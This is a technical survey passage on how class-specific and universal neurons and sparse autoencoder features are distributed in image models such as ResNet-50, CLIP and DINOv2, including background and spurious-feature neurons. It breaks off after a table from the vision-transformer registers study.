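Applying the penalty from the start removed the early rise and lowered accuracy on both the training and validation images. When the penalty began at epoch 5, the network did almost as well as one without it. Starting it anywhere from epoch 1 to epoch 5 gave similar results, so only the first epoch seemed to matter. Encouraging selectivity during the first epochs also lowered accuracy. Whether selectivity was penalized or encouraged, the network temporarily predicted a few classes too often.

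Ranadive and colleagues' results support the claim that a strong penalty on selectivity in the first epoch slows learning, but not their stronger conclusion that early selectivity is critical to successful training. In one run, they removed the penalty after the first four epochs, and the network caught up by about epoch 20 even though it had missed the early rise in selectivity. When they left the penalty on, the network had not recovered after 60 epochs.

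The size of the penalty may also explain part of the damage. At *α* = −20, an average index of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss. An untrained network that gives all 1,000 classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, so the penalty can be nearly as large as the classification loss early in training. A much weaker penalty, with *α* = −1, made little difference whenever it started.

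They attribute the early rise to the network behaving almost like a linear model at first. A linear model can't build complex features in stages, so all the layers learn crude class detectors together. Skip connections, which carry a layer's output past later layers, let the last layers reuse the detectors from earlier ones. As training continues, the early layers learn more general features, and any class-selective neurons still there are left over from the start of training.

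As evidence, Ranadive and colleagues compared layers using centred kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two layers represent the same images. Module 4 was very similar to module 7 and to the final classification layer in the first few epochs, and much less similar afterwards. This fits the explanation, but similar layers don't have to be linear, and the team presents the idea as speculation. They also leave open how early selectivity would help a network learn.

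### Vision transformers

Vision transformers develop much like convolutional networks, even though they can combine information from the whole picture in the first layer and so could in principle have object detectors there. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled neurons in four vision transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons. An automatic method compared each neuron's top-activating images with 20,000 common English words and chose the best match.

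Colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last, where objects, animals and plants dominated. Many neurons in the early layers shared a label. In the first layer of one model, 19 neurons had the label "green", while most labels in the late layers occurred only once or twice. The early layers had fewer than 100 different labels each, and this number roughly doubled in later layers. ResNet-50 showed the same general progression.

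These labels suggest a shift from shared properties to particular kinds of things, but they don't measure how many classes activate a neuron. A neuron with the label "animal" could respond to hundreds of ImageNet classes. Dorszewski and colleagues also kept only neurons that matched their labels better than the layer average, which left about 310 to 330 of the 768. The discarded neurons probably include many polysemantic ones, which a single word describes badly.

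Further training can move the balance back towards shared properties. Retraining three of the transformers to distinguish eight types of blood cell raised the share of colour and texture neurons and lowered the share of object neurons, which makes sense for a task in which colour and shape matter most.

*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that every layer of the vision transformer ViT-B-16 has neurons that contribute more to specific classes. Contribution to a prediction differs from activation, though, so a neuron that matters greatly for one class may still be active on many others.

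The largest model with measurements over training is OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, an openly available version of CLIP. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) ran striped patterns at 36 angles through the model's saved training checkpoints and tested whether each neuron preferred a particular angle. Edges at a given angle occur in pictures of almost anything, so a neuron that prefers one angle is a good candidate for a shared-property neuron.

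The early layers developed their preference for particular angles very early in training. By the end, the early and middle layers had more neurons with this preference than an untrained copy of the model, while the deep layers had lost some of their selectivity. Mohan and colleagues interpret the loss as a shift towards the meaning of the picture. That is plausible, but the test used striped patterns, which contain no objects, so it can't show what the deep neurons respond to instead.

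This differs from the early rise in class selectivity in ResNet-50, but the two results are compatible. A neuron can prefer edges at one angle and also respond more to classes in which such edges are common. None of these studies measured both kinds of selectivity in the same network over training.

### Entropy on simple shapes

*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* gives a distribution for all 24,576 MLP output neurons of CLIP ViT-L/14, based on the 500 synthetic pictures mentioned earlier, which each contain one to five objects. For each neuron, the study computed the entropy over 16 visual features in its top 30 pictures: five shapes, six colours and five positions.

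The neurons with the lowest entropy had clear preferences, but often for several features at once. For example, neuron 563 in layer 16 responded to circles, squares and the colour pink. Neurons with high entropy showed no consistent pattern. According to the paper, they may still be meaningful, because the features they prefer may be rare or missing in such simple pictures. For instance, the pictures contain no dog faces for a dog-face neuron to respond to.

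Low entropy means something different here than in the previous section, because it is measured over visual features rather than classes. A neuron that responds only to pink would count as selective in this test, but it would be a shared-property neuron, since on ordinary photographs it would probably be active on flamingos, flowers and many other classes.

The possible range of scores is also narrow. Every object has a shape, a colour and a position, so even a perfect pink detector's top pictures will contain a mixture of shapes and positions. If each of those pictures contained one pink object, with shapes and positions evenly mixed, the detector's entropy would be about 2.17 nats, compared with about 2.77 for a neuron with no preference. With several objects per picture, the difference would usually be smaller.

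### Two groups or a continuum?

The evidence favours a continuum from narrowly to broadly selective neurons, with more neurons towards the narrow end in later layers. If neurons formed two natural groups, a histogram of their selectivity scores should have two peaks with few neurons between them. None of these studies reports such a gap.

The fifth layer of VGG-M is the best example, since roughly 30% of its neurons had top images from 20 to 40 classes, which puts them between the narrowest 20% and the broader rest. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* also plots how quickly activation falls over the 400 strongest images for a sample of neurons in each layer. Some curves fall steeply, some stay almost flat, and others are in between. The plots cover only a sample of neurons and 400 of the dataset's 1.2 million images, but they are consistent with the class counts.

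The ResNet-50 results can't settle the question, because they are averages over many neurons. A module average of 0.4 could mean that every neuron scores 0.4, or that half score 0 and half score 0.8. The CLIP study covers individual neurons, but it picks out selective neurons by ranking them, without identifying a separate low-entropy group.

Polysemantic neurons make up part of the middle of the range. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) grouped the image patches that most activated such neurons into clusters of similar content. In the late layer it examined, most of the neurons it could split had two or three clusters. One neuron's patches divided about 54% to 44%, while another neuron in the same layer responded consistently to dog faces.

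In 2026, Dravid and colleagues found that, as vision models get larger, recurring neurons more often respond to a single visual feature, while the other neurons do so less often. They divided the neurons beforehand, according to whether a matching neuron existed in another model, so the result doesn't by itself show that neurons form two distinct groups. The averages of two such groups can move apart even if the individual scores overlap.

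## What do the distributions look like for sparse autoencoder features?

When researchers plot activation frequency against activation magnitude for SAEs trained on CLIP, most features fall into two large clusters with a gap between them. The counts for ordinary neurons showed no such gap. The gap mainly separates features with a recognisable meaning from features that are almost never active. The meaningful cluster contains both class-specific and universal features, along with many in between.

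### Two clusters in CLIP's class token

One of the first SAEs for an image model, from 2024, works on CLIP's class token. It rewrites the token's 1,024 numbers as 65,536 features. Each image has only one class token, so each feature has one activation per image and needs no averaging over patches.

On a sample of 524,288 ImageNet images, every feature was active at least once, and an average of 26 features were active per image. This average is called L0, and dividing it by the number of features *m* gives the average activation frequency:

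$$\bar s = \frac{L_0}{m} = \frac{26}{65{,}536} \approx 0.0004$$

The average feature was therefore active on 0.04% of the images, less than half the share of a single ImageNet class (0.1%).

This average describes few of the features well, because they form two clusters that differ most clearly in activation magnitude. The lower cluster contains almost all the features. They activate rarely and weakly, and their label entropy is high because the images that activate them seem to be a random mixture of classes. The upper cluster is much smaller, and most of its features have lower label entropy.

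The features in the lower cluster also have encoder weights, which determine what activates them, that point in almost the same direction, so an image that activates one tends to activate many others. In a smaller version of the SAE, with 16,384 features, one image activated 6,458 of them, although the average was about 26. Bricken and colleagues had found a similar cluster in their SAEs for a language model.

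Tens of thousands of features on the plot have high label entropy but point in roughly the same direction, which is probably not a useful one. If we called every high-entropy feature universal, most of the features we counted would come from this cluster.

The SAE's developer suspected that ImageNet has too little variety to make use of 65,536 features, since CLIP was trained on a much larger and more diverse collection of images. But the version with a quarter as many features had a very similar plot, so the SAE's size is probably not the whole explanation.

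The upper cluster contains both kinds of feature. One responds to border terriers, a single ImageNet class. Others respond to pixelated pictures, taxidermy, the 1950s or animals eating other animals. The top images for an "Italy" feature include Italian writing, several ambulances and a dog photo with a watermark from a website ending in ".it". These examples were chosen because they were interesting, so they don't show how common such features are, but a feature with high label entropy can clearly still have a meaning unrelated to the class labels. By comparison, CLIP's ordinary neurons in the same part of the network all seemed polysemantic, typically combining three or four unrelated things.

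### Clusters when the SAE includes patches

Lim and colleagues first repeated the class-token experiment with the same settings and got an average of about 29 active features per image instead of 26. They then trained their main SAE, which has 49,152 features, on activations from layer 11 of 12 in a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16. This time they included all 196 patches as well as the class token. The frequency-magnitude plot described earlier comes from this SAE.

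The plot again has two large clusters, one of rarely and weakly active features in the lower left and one of frequently and strongly active features in the upper right, with a small third cluster near the centre. The upper-right cluster is denser than in an SAE trained only on class tokens, plausibly because patches contain local details, such as a dog's nose, that a summary of the whole picture can leave out.

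Interpretable features were more common in the upper right. Among them, those with high label entropy tended to represent a shared style, while those with low label entropy had a more distinctive subject, such as a specific class. The difference between class-specific and universal features therefore appears as a difference in label entropy, shown by colour, within one cluster, and is largely unrelated to the gap between the clusters.

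A feature's position on the plot also depends on the dataset, and a feature that looks meaningless on one dataset may have a clear meaning on another. Lim and colleagues ran their SAE on collections of flower, pet and food images without retraining it. A feature for hockey and skating had a low magnitude on the flowers and pets, and its top images there made little sense. Its magnitude was higher on the food collection, where its top images included a hockey game in the background and a game character on roller skates.

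They also trained SAEs on layers 2, 5 and 8. For one patch in a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, the strongest features in layer 11 represented the bridge, while those in layers 5 and 8 represented its triangular shape. The strongest features in layer 2 were harder to interpret. This is only one picture, but the pattern matches the shift from shared properties to objects that other studies found in ordinary neurons.

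### Removing features from CLIP

Lim and colleagues then tested whether the features matter for classification. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its summary of the picture with its summary of a caption for each class. With its original activations, it classified 68.25% of the ImageNet test images correctly. Replacing the activations in layer 11 with the SAE's reconstruction lowered accuracy to 64.82%, and setting every feature to zero lowered it to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

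To find out which features carried the information, they ranked the features separately for each class. A feature's score was the number of patches in that class's training images on which its activation exceeded 0.2. Removing the top features for each class lowered accuracy sharply, while removing the same number of random features, or of the features most active across the whole dataset, made little difference unless many were removed.

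The features most active across the whole dataset are the closest this experiment has to universal features, so the result suggests that CLIP can classify ImageNet pictures without its most universal ones.

The comparison with random features is less informative because removing features that are already at zero changes nothing. Only about 149 of the 49,152 features are active on an average patch or class token, so a random set of 100 would include an average of about 0.3 active ones.

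The ranking also relies on class labels, and Chatzoudis and colleagues contrast this with their own label-free method. If the SAE keeps only the top features for a picture's true class, the selection itself gives CLIP information about the correct answer. A class's top features also needn't be specific to that class. A fur feature, for example, could be among the top features for a hundred kinds of animal. The experiment shows that some SAE features carry a lot of information about class, but not that they are class-specific.

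### How many features are class-specific?

The most direct count comes from Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*. They trained a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, on ImageNet for 300 epochs, and trained separate SAEs on the class token at different layers and stages of training. They then sorted the features by how their activation was distributed over the classes in 50,000 test images:

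- A feature is class-specific if its second-highest class has less than half the activation of its highest class.
- It is a "superclass" feature if its top 2 to 10 classes have similar activations, the next class has less than half the activation of the lowest of them, and the top classes all belong directly to the same category in WordNet, the dictionary database from which ImageNet takes its classes.
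- All remaining features count as "other".

| Training epoch | Class-specific | Superclass | Other | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0 | 755 | 825 |
| 100 | 259 | 22 | 678 | 959 |
| 200 | 401 | 35 | 872 | 1,308 |
| 300 | 461 | 42 | 903 | 1,406 |

The class-specific share rose from 8% after the first epoch to 33% at the end of training, with most of the increase in the first 100 epochs. Superclass features reached only 3%. The counts combine features from more than one layer, since each SAE has only 960.

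The "other" group, still 64% at the end, includes polysemantic features and features with no recognisable meaning as well as features for shared properties, so it can't be used as a count of universal features.

The class-specific group may be too large as well, because the rule compares only the top two classes. Suppose a feature gets 4% of its activation from one class, 1.9% from the next and the remaining 94.1% from hundreds of others. The rule would count it as class-specific, but its label entropy would be higher than that of a feature that gets most of its activation from a single class.

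The size of the SAE also affects the result. Järve and colleagues found high label entropy in the deeper layers, where we would expect more class-specific features. They suggest that 960 features are too few to give each of the 1,000 classes its own. The average activation frequency supports this explanation. Their SAE keeps about 32 of its 960 features active per image, so the average feature activates on about 3.3% of images. That is as many images as 33 ImageNet classes contain, and about 80 times the average frequency in the 65,536-feature SAE for CLIP.

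Repeating the experiment on a dataset with only ten broad classes gave high label entropy in the early layers instead. *SALVE* (2025) also reports strongly class-specific SAE features in a larger vision transformer. The share of class-specific features therefore depends on the SAE and the labels as well as the image model, so the 33% figure shouldn't be applied to other models.

### Between one class and all classes

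Many features respond to more than one class but far fewer than all of them. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, tested whether such features correspond to natural groups. WordNet arranges meanings in a hierarchy, so that "Pembroke corgi" belongs to "corgi", which belongs to "dog". For each feature, they took the set *C* of ImageNet classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet group *h* that contains them all. If *L*(*h*) is the set of all ImageNet classes in that group, the feature's ontological coverage is

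$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}$$

A feature that is active on eight of the ten classes in a group has a coverage of 0.8. A second measure, LCH height (for "lowest common hypernym"), is the average number of steps in the hierarchy from the feature's classes up to the group. A low height means a narrow group, such as whales, and a high height means a broad one, such as animals.

Both measures are necessary because coverage alone can't separate class-specific features from universal ones. Coverage is 1 for a feature that responds to a single class, but it is also 1 for a feature that responds to all 1,000 classes, because the smallest group containing those classes is the whole of ImageNet.

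Coverage is also very sensitive to stray activations, as Olson and colleagues acknowledge. If the feature with a coverage of 0.8 were also active on one unrelated class, the smallest group containing all nine classes might have 500 classes. The feature's coverage would fall to 9 / 500, or 0.018.

They trained SAEs on the class token in all 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model. In layer 24, most features responded either to a single class or to many dissimilar classes. Of all these results, this comes closest to showing separate groups of class-specific and universal features. In later layers, more features covered natural groups of classes. Layer 36 had 90 features that responded to every class in a group of two or more and to nothing else, including features for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. DINOv2 learned these categories without labels.

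Such features are rare, but far more common than expected by chance. Over all 40 layers, 479 of the 491,520 SAE features (about 0.1%) had a coverage above 0.99. Only 6 of 491,520 random directions reached that level, and none of the model's 61,440 original units did. The number of features that mostly follow a natural group is probably higher, because one stray class can greatly lower a feature's score.

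The two bird features from Chatzoudis and colleagues show how gradually activation frequency can fall from class to class. Feature 511, the gull feature, is active on at least 70% of the pictures in ten classes, but also on 53% of horned puffins, 40% of white pelicans, 17% of brown pelicans and 10% of red-breasted mergansers. The frequency for feature 3067, the throat-and-eye pattern, falls from 60% for ringed kingfishers to 40% and 30% for two other kingfishers and 10% for frigatebirds.

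The number of classes a feature responds to therefore depends on the cut-off. If a class counts only when the feature is active on at least half of that class's pictures, feature 3067 responds to one class and feature 511 to eleven. With a cut-off of 10%, feature 3067 responds to at least nine classes and feature 511 to at least fourteen. Feature 3067 would be class-specific under the first cut-off and fairly broad under the second.

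### Denser features than in language models

SAEs for image models often have many more active features than SAEs for language models. In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) released more than 80 trained SAEs for image models. Their SAEs for CLIP ViT-B/32 typically had more than 500 active features per patch. SAEs for GPT-2 Small, a language model, usually have 12 to 74 per token (a word or part of a word) and explain a comparable share of the variance.

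They suggest four possible reasons:

- Pictures may simply contain more information than text.
- CLIP ViT-B/32 divides a picture into about 50 tokens, while GPT-2 can process 1,024 at once, so each patch may have to carry more.
- The class token and the patches do different jobs and may need different numbers of features.
- Researchers developed the training methods for language models, and these methods may not suit images.

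Their measurements support the last explanation, at least for the class token. In the last layer of CLIP, a standard SAE with a very weak sparsity penalty had 386 active features on average and explained 65% of the variance. An SAE that kept only the 64 largest activations explained 84%, so much of the standard SAE's density can't have been necessary.

Most of the standard SAEs for patches had between about 750 and 1,000 active features and explained 99% of the variance. In layer 10, a much stronger penalty reduced the number of active features to 89, but the variance explained fell to 72%. Joseph and colleagues also found that their SAEs with 64 or 128 active features still contained polysemantic features, which suggests that those limits may have been too strict.

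Patches don't always need hundreds of features. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE for DINOv2 that explains more than 88% of the variance, although it was limited to an average of eight active features per token, out of 32,000. DINOv2 and CLIP are different models, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it is another reason not to treat the figure of 500 as a property of images in general.

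Density per patch also has a large effect on activation frequency per image. If 500 of 49,152 features are active on each patch, the average feature is active on about 1% of patches. If patches were independent, the chance that such a feature was active on at least one of the 50 tokens in a picture would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0102)^{50} \approx 0.40$$

A feature that is rare among patches could then be active on 40% of images. The real figure will usually be lower, because patches in the same image tend to share features. Even so, a feature's position on the plot can be very different depending on whether activation frequency is measured per patch or per image.

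### Are dense features noise?

Training pushes an SAE to keep its features inactive, so a feature that is often active can look like a training failure. The best test of this idea is *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, which examines Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, using the 10% threshold mentioned earlier.

The researchers took the dense features of an SAE on layer 25, removed the directions they span from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense features, though it should have developed them again if training itself produced them. When the researchers instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense features, the new SAE still had many dense ones. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense features.

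Many of the dense features came in pairs that pointed in nearly opposite directions. SAE feature activations can't be negative, so it takes two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is usually far from zero, one or the other feature is active on almost every token. Each would be active about half the time, even though the pair represents a single meaningful quantity.

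Some dense features tracked a token's position in a sentence, paragraph or document. Others made the model more likely to predict words beginning with a particular letter, or affected the certainty of its predictions. But the researchers could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and suspect some are noisy mixtures of several sparse ones. The retraining test shows that dense features reflect something in the model's activations, but not that each one has a single meaning.

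The evidence for image models is less direct but supports the same view. Fel and colleagues conclude that DINOv2's activations are partly dense. They also found pairs of features with opposite directions, and positional information throughout the image. Some features are active everywhere in an image except on the object to be classified.

A feature can also be dense because its subject is common in the dataset. More than a tenth of ImageNet's pictures show dogs, so a feature that responded to every dog would exceed the 10% threshold and still have an obvious meaning.

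High frequency alone is a poor reason to discard an image feature as noise. For instance, a feature that detected the top left corner of a picture would be active on one patch of every image. Measured per image, it would always be active, regardless of what the picture shows, but a map of its active patches would make its meaning obvious.

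## Do universal neurons detect plain backgrounds and other shared properties?

Photographs of unrelated things often have similar backgrounds or surroundings. A catalogue may show a lemon, a wristwatch and a toaster against the same white paper, and ducks and hippopotamuses both stand in water. A neuron that detected the paper or the water would therefore be universal. There is good evidence for neurons that detect shared surroundings such as water and tree branches, but much weaker evidence for neurons that detect plain backgrounds. No published study seems to report a neuron or SAE feature that detects plain or white backgrounds in general. Some neurons in vision transformers activate on plain patches, but probably not because they represent the background.

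### What the statistics would look like

Take a hypothetical case. A plain background appears in 40% of the images in 500 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, mostly household goods, and in 2% of the images in the other 500, mostly wild animals. All classes are the same size. If a neuron detects plain backgrounds perfectly and always at the same strength, its activation frequency is

$$\frac{500 \times 0.40 + 500 \times 0.02}{1{,}000} = 0.21$$

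Each household class supplies 0.40 / 210, or 0.19%, of the neuron's total activation, and each animal class supplies 0.02 / 210, or 0.0095%. The label entropy is therefore

$$H = -500 \left(\tfrac{0.40}{210} \ln \tfrac{0.40}{210}\right) - 500 \left(\tfrac{0.02}{210} \ln \tfrac{0.02}{210}\right) \approx 5.97 + 0.44 = 6.41$$

The maximum entropy for 1,000 classes is ln 1,000, or 6.91. An entropy of 6.41 is equivalent to about 606 equally active classes, even though 500 of the classes supply less than 5% of the neuron's activation. Entropy barely reflects this imbalance because it is logarithmic. Even a neuron that responded equally to 500 classes and not at all to the other 500 would score only ln 2, or 0.69, below the maximum.

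Label entropy computed from the top ten images would show even less. Ten images drawn at random from those that activate this neuron come from ten different classes about 92% of the time, which gives the highest possible entropy. The class selectivity index is 0.31. A list of activation frequencies by class is more useful than any of these numbers, because it shows that the neuron activates on 40% of images in half the classes and on 2% in the other half.

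Such a detector would be useful to a classifier despite its high entropy. Without knowing the neuron's activation, an image has a 50% chance of belonging to one of the household classes. If the neuron is active, the chance rises to 0.40 / 0.42, or 95%. The activation doesn't help distinguish a toaster from a wristwatch, but it is evidence that the image doesn't show a hippopotamus.

Activation magnitude can make a background neuron look more important than it is. Suppose the labelled object covers 35.8% of the picture, the ImageNet average, and the rest is plain, which leaves about 126 of 196 patches plain. A neuron with an activation of 8 on each plain patch has a mean activation of 5.1. A neuron that detects a small part of the object, with an activation of 8 on five patches, has the same maximum but a mean of 0.2.

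These statistics also can't identify which property a neuron detects. Catalogue photographs tend to have a plain background, soft shadows, a centred object and no people, and a neuron that detects any one of these would have similar statistics.

### Direct evidence for background neurons

The nearest thing to a plain-background neuron is in *A sparse null code emerges in deep neural networks*, a 2023 workshop paper by Robinson, Drenkow and colleagues. They studied three vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows parts of its design from transformers. In every model, one pattern of activation recurred at positions in the background or in large, even areas of texture. In ConvNeXt, the pattern consisted mostly of a single channel, or neuron, and seemed to appear at all background positions.

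Robinson and colleagues call this pattern a null code because they think it marks regions that don't help identify the object. The pattern was almost the same whatever the image showed. In a CLIP model, they took the clearest example from each of 500 images and found an average correlation of 0.996 between them.

The ConvNeXt channel appears to respond to both forests and white paper when they are in the background, whereas the neuron in the hypothetical case would be inactive on a photograph with a forest behind the object. The channel would therefore be active on nearly every photograph, so it would count as always active in statistics that use one value per image.

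The evidence about the channel is also limited. The ConvNeXt results come from 24 images, and Robinson and colleagues judged by eye that the active positions were in the background. They didn't change the backgrounds to test whether the response changed.

Other reports of background features are based on examples. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) trained several kinds of SAE, each with 200 features, on DINOv2's activations for a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One kind, SpaDE, had features that separated foreground from background, along with features for fish fins, church windows and dogs' ears. Fel and colleagues reported similar features, which are active everywhere except on the object. In both cases the features seem to mark where the background is, and there is no sign that it has to be plain.

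Network Dissection, a method for labelling neurons, could test for a plain-background neuron more systematically. As Feucht and Bau explain, it compares the area where a neuron is highly active with the area where a separate segmentation model finds a concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}$$

If a plain wall covers 120 patches and the neuron is highly active on 100 patches, 90 of them on the wall, the IoU is 90 / 130, or 0.69. In later convolutional layers, the method found neurons for heads and fur, which many classes of animal share. These neurons and the colour neurons that other studies found in early layers are good examples of shared-property neurons. But the method can only find concepts that the segmentation model recognises, so it would miss a plain-background neuron unless "plain background" were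 one of them.

### Neurons for water and branches

*Salient Imagenet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) provides the largest collection of evidence on shared surroundings. Singla and Feizi studied which neurons a classifier relies on for each class, and whether those neurons respond to the object (a "core" property) or to something that tends to appear with it (a "spurious" property).

They used a ResNet-50 whose training included small image changes designed to fool it, because the neurons of such "robust" models are easier to interpret. The layer just before the output has 2,048 neurons. For each class *i*, they ranked the neurons by importance:

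$$IV_{i,j} = \bar r_j(i) \, w_{i,j}$$

Here *r̄*<sub>j</sub>(*i*) is neuron *j*'s mean activation on the training images that the model assigns to class *i*, and *w*<sub>i,j</sub> is the weight that connects the neuron to that class. A neuron scores highly if it is active on those images and has a positive weight for the class.

Singla and Feizi took the top five neurons for each of 232 classes, giving 1,160 class-neuron pairs. For each pair, five online workers saw the five images of the class that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of where the neuron was active, and versions of the images altered to increase the activation. In 160 pairs (14%), spread over 93 classes, the majority judged that the neuron focused on the background or a separate object.

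Some neurons were spurious for several classes. Neuron 1541 responds to tree branches in pictures of titi monkeys and juncos (a kind of bird), and neuron 2025 responds to food in pictures of plates and ice cream. Neuron 925 was spurious for drakes, black swans, red-breasted mergansers, American coots and hippopotamuses. It is very probably a water detector, because all five animals live in or near water and Singla and Feizi give water as an example of a spurious region for the drake.

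The same surroundings can matter much more for one class than for another. Singla and Feizi took the 65 images of each class on which a neuron was most active, added noise to the region where it was active, and gave the images to a standard ResNet-50. For neuron 925, the results were:

| Class | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Drake | 41.5 |
| Hippopotamus | 27.7 |
| Black swan | 4.6 |
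| Red-breasted merganser | 3.1 |
| American coot | 3.1 |

The last two figures represent only two images each. Neuron 925 was the robust model's most important neuron for the merganser class, but noise in its region hardly affected the standard model's accuracy on that class.

Larger regions receive more noise in total, which could exaggerate the effect of backgrounds. But for the drake, the effect remained when the total noise was about equal. Noise in the region of neuron 736, which the workers judged to be core, lowered accuracy by only 6.2 points, compared with 41.5 for neuron 925.

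The 14% doesn't measure the share of neurons that detect shared surroundings, for three reasons. First, it counts pairs, not neurons, so neuron 925 is counted five times. Second, the ranking selects neurons that contribute strongly to a particular class, so a plain-background neuron that gave a little support to 500 classes might never reach the top five for any of them. Third, a core neuron can also be universal. Workers judged neuron 1339 to be core for both the drake and the jacamar, a tropical bird.

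The workers also judged each neuron on images from one class at a time. In a second check, they agreed for 152 of the 160 spurious pairs that the neuron focused on the same thing in the top five and bottom five of the 65 images. This shows that the neuron is consistent within a class, but not that it detects the same thing in different classes. Neuron 961, for example, is spurious for missiles, projectiles and sandbars. It could detect something that images of all three classes contain, such as open sky, or it could be polysemantic.

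### Surroundings without the object

If a neuron or feature detects an object's surroundings, it should respond to them when the object is missing. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) tested this with real photographs in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They also used a robust ResNet-50, but looked at combinations of neurons instead of single ones.

For each class, they multiplied every neuron's activation by its weight for that class, and then used principal component analysis to find the combinations that varied most among the class's training images. The score that the model gives to class *k* for an image *x* is then a sum of contributions from these components:

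$$f_k(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$$

One component of the class "hummingbird" represents bird feeders. A feeder is fully visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%.

To make the search manageable, Neuhaus and colleagues generated an artificial image for each of a class's 128 most variable components by raising that component's contribution. They kept the ten components whose images made the model most confident in the class. One researcher reviewed these for all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, and a second checked the result. They found 322 spurious components in 233 classes.

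Neuhaus and colleagues then collected photographs that contained the spurious feature but not the object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled pictures of bird feeders as hummingbirds, even when the only animals in the picture were bees. This is stronger evidence than the effect of adding noise to part of a picture, because the photographs are real and the object is absent. The surroundings alone can produce the prediction, although this test doesn't identify a single neuron responsible for it.

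A neuron that detects surroundings doesn't have to be universal. In ImageNet's training images, hummingbird feeders appear only with hummingbirds, so a neuron that responded only to feeders would have a label entropy of zero and count as a hummingbird neuron. Other surroundings appear with more than one class, as water jets do with fireboats and fountains. Whether a background neuron looks class-specific or universal depends partly on which photographs are in the dataset.

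### Background features in CLIP

More recently, in *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) trained an SAE on a CLIP model and sorted the SAE's features into three groups for each ImageNet class. Target features represent the object itself, context features represent other things in the picture, and bias features are the context features that are unusually strong in that class. For example, about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtle pictures show a beach and only 15% are underwater, so a beach feature is a bias feature for this class.

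To separate target from context, they covered up parts of each picture. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be how well CLIP matches picture *x* with the name of class *y*, and let *m* mark the region where the feature is active. Necessity *N* and sufficiency *S* are averages over the pictures of the class:

$$N = \text{avg}\,\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x \text{ without } m)}, \qquad S = \text{avg}\,\frac{P(y \mid \text{only } m)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

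Suppose a turtle picture has a match of 0.25. If covering the shell lowers it to 0.20 and showing only the shell gives 0.24, then *N* is 1.25, *S* is 0.96 and their average is 1.11. If covering the sand gives 0.24 and showing only the sand gives 0.18, the average is (1.04 + 0.72) / 2 = 0.88. A feature counts as a target if its average is far enough above the mean for the class, so the shell would probably qualify and the sand would not.

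Choi and Lim found an average of 2.45 bias features per class across the datasets they examined. They also checked whether single SAE features match labelled properties, choosing the best feature for each property on training images and testing it on new ones. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.78 for backgrounds in Waterbirds, a bird dataset, and 0.57 for textures. Single SAE features can therefore recognise some backgrounds fairly well, although these backgrounds were labelled as land or water, not as plain.

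Their features located large regions such as lakes better than small objects. On a set of pictures labelled with 150 kinds of region, the features' activation maps scored 0.399, where 1 is a perfect outline. The attention maps of two models that describe pictures in words scored 0.302 and 0.098. With outlines this imprecise, a test that relies on covering exactly the right patches could easily cover the wrong ones.

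The land and water features in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* come from the same dataset, Waterbirds, which consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water, so the background can change while the bird stays the same. The study selected SAE features whose average activation was higher on one background than on the other and set them to zero.

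CLIP then became slightly better at telling waterbirds from landbirds. In layer 2, which gave the best result, accuracy rose from 68.81% to 71.95% overall, and from 22.43% to 24.61% on the hardest combination of bird and background. Six of the 12 layers showed no change. A looser rule, which allowed small losses on the other combinations, raised accuracy on the hardest one to 36.6% in layer 5.

The improvement suggests that some of these features carry background information that misleads CLIP. Applying the same procedure to CLIP's original neurons changed nothing in any layer. The study suggests that widespread properties such as backgrounds may be easiest to separate in early layers, before they mix with other information. But the features were chosen by comparing two backgrounds in pictures of birds, so the study can't show whether they respond to the same backgrounds behind furniture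 or vehicles.

Lim and colleagues' shared-style features in CLIP may also detect shared properties. None of these studies reports a feature for plain backgrounds among the tens of thousands they examined. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because nobody was looking for one.

### When background patches don't describe the background

In vision transformers, neurons may also respond on plain backgrounds because the patches there hold information about the whole picture. Each patch's representation initially describes one part of the picture, but later layers can overwrite it. Some transformers seem to reuse patches with little useful content to store this wider information.

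Darcet, Oquab and colleagues discovered this while investigating why DINOv2 was bad at locating objects (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023). They measured the norm, or length, of each patch's vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patches had a norm below 100, but 2.37% were above 150. These high-norm patches were usually very similar to their neighbours at the start of the network, and many were in uniform areas of background.

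They then tested what information the patches contained by training simple classifiers on one patch at a time:

| Information tested | Normal patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| Its position in the picture | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| ImageNet class of the picture | 65.8% correct | 69.0% correct |
| Type of aircraft in the picture | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct |

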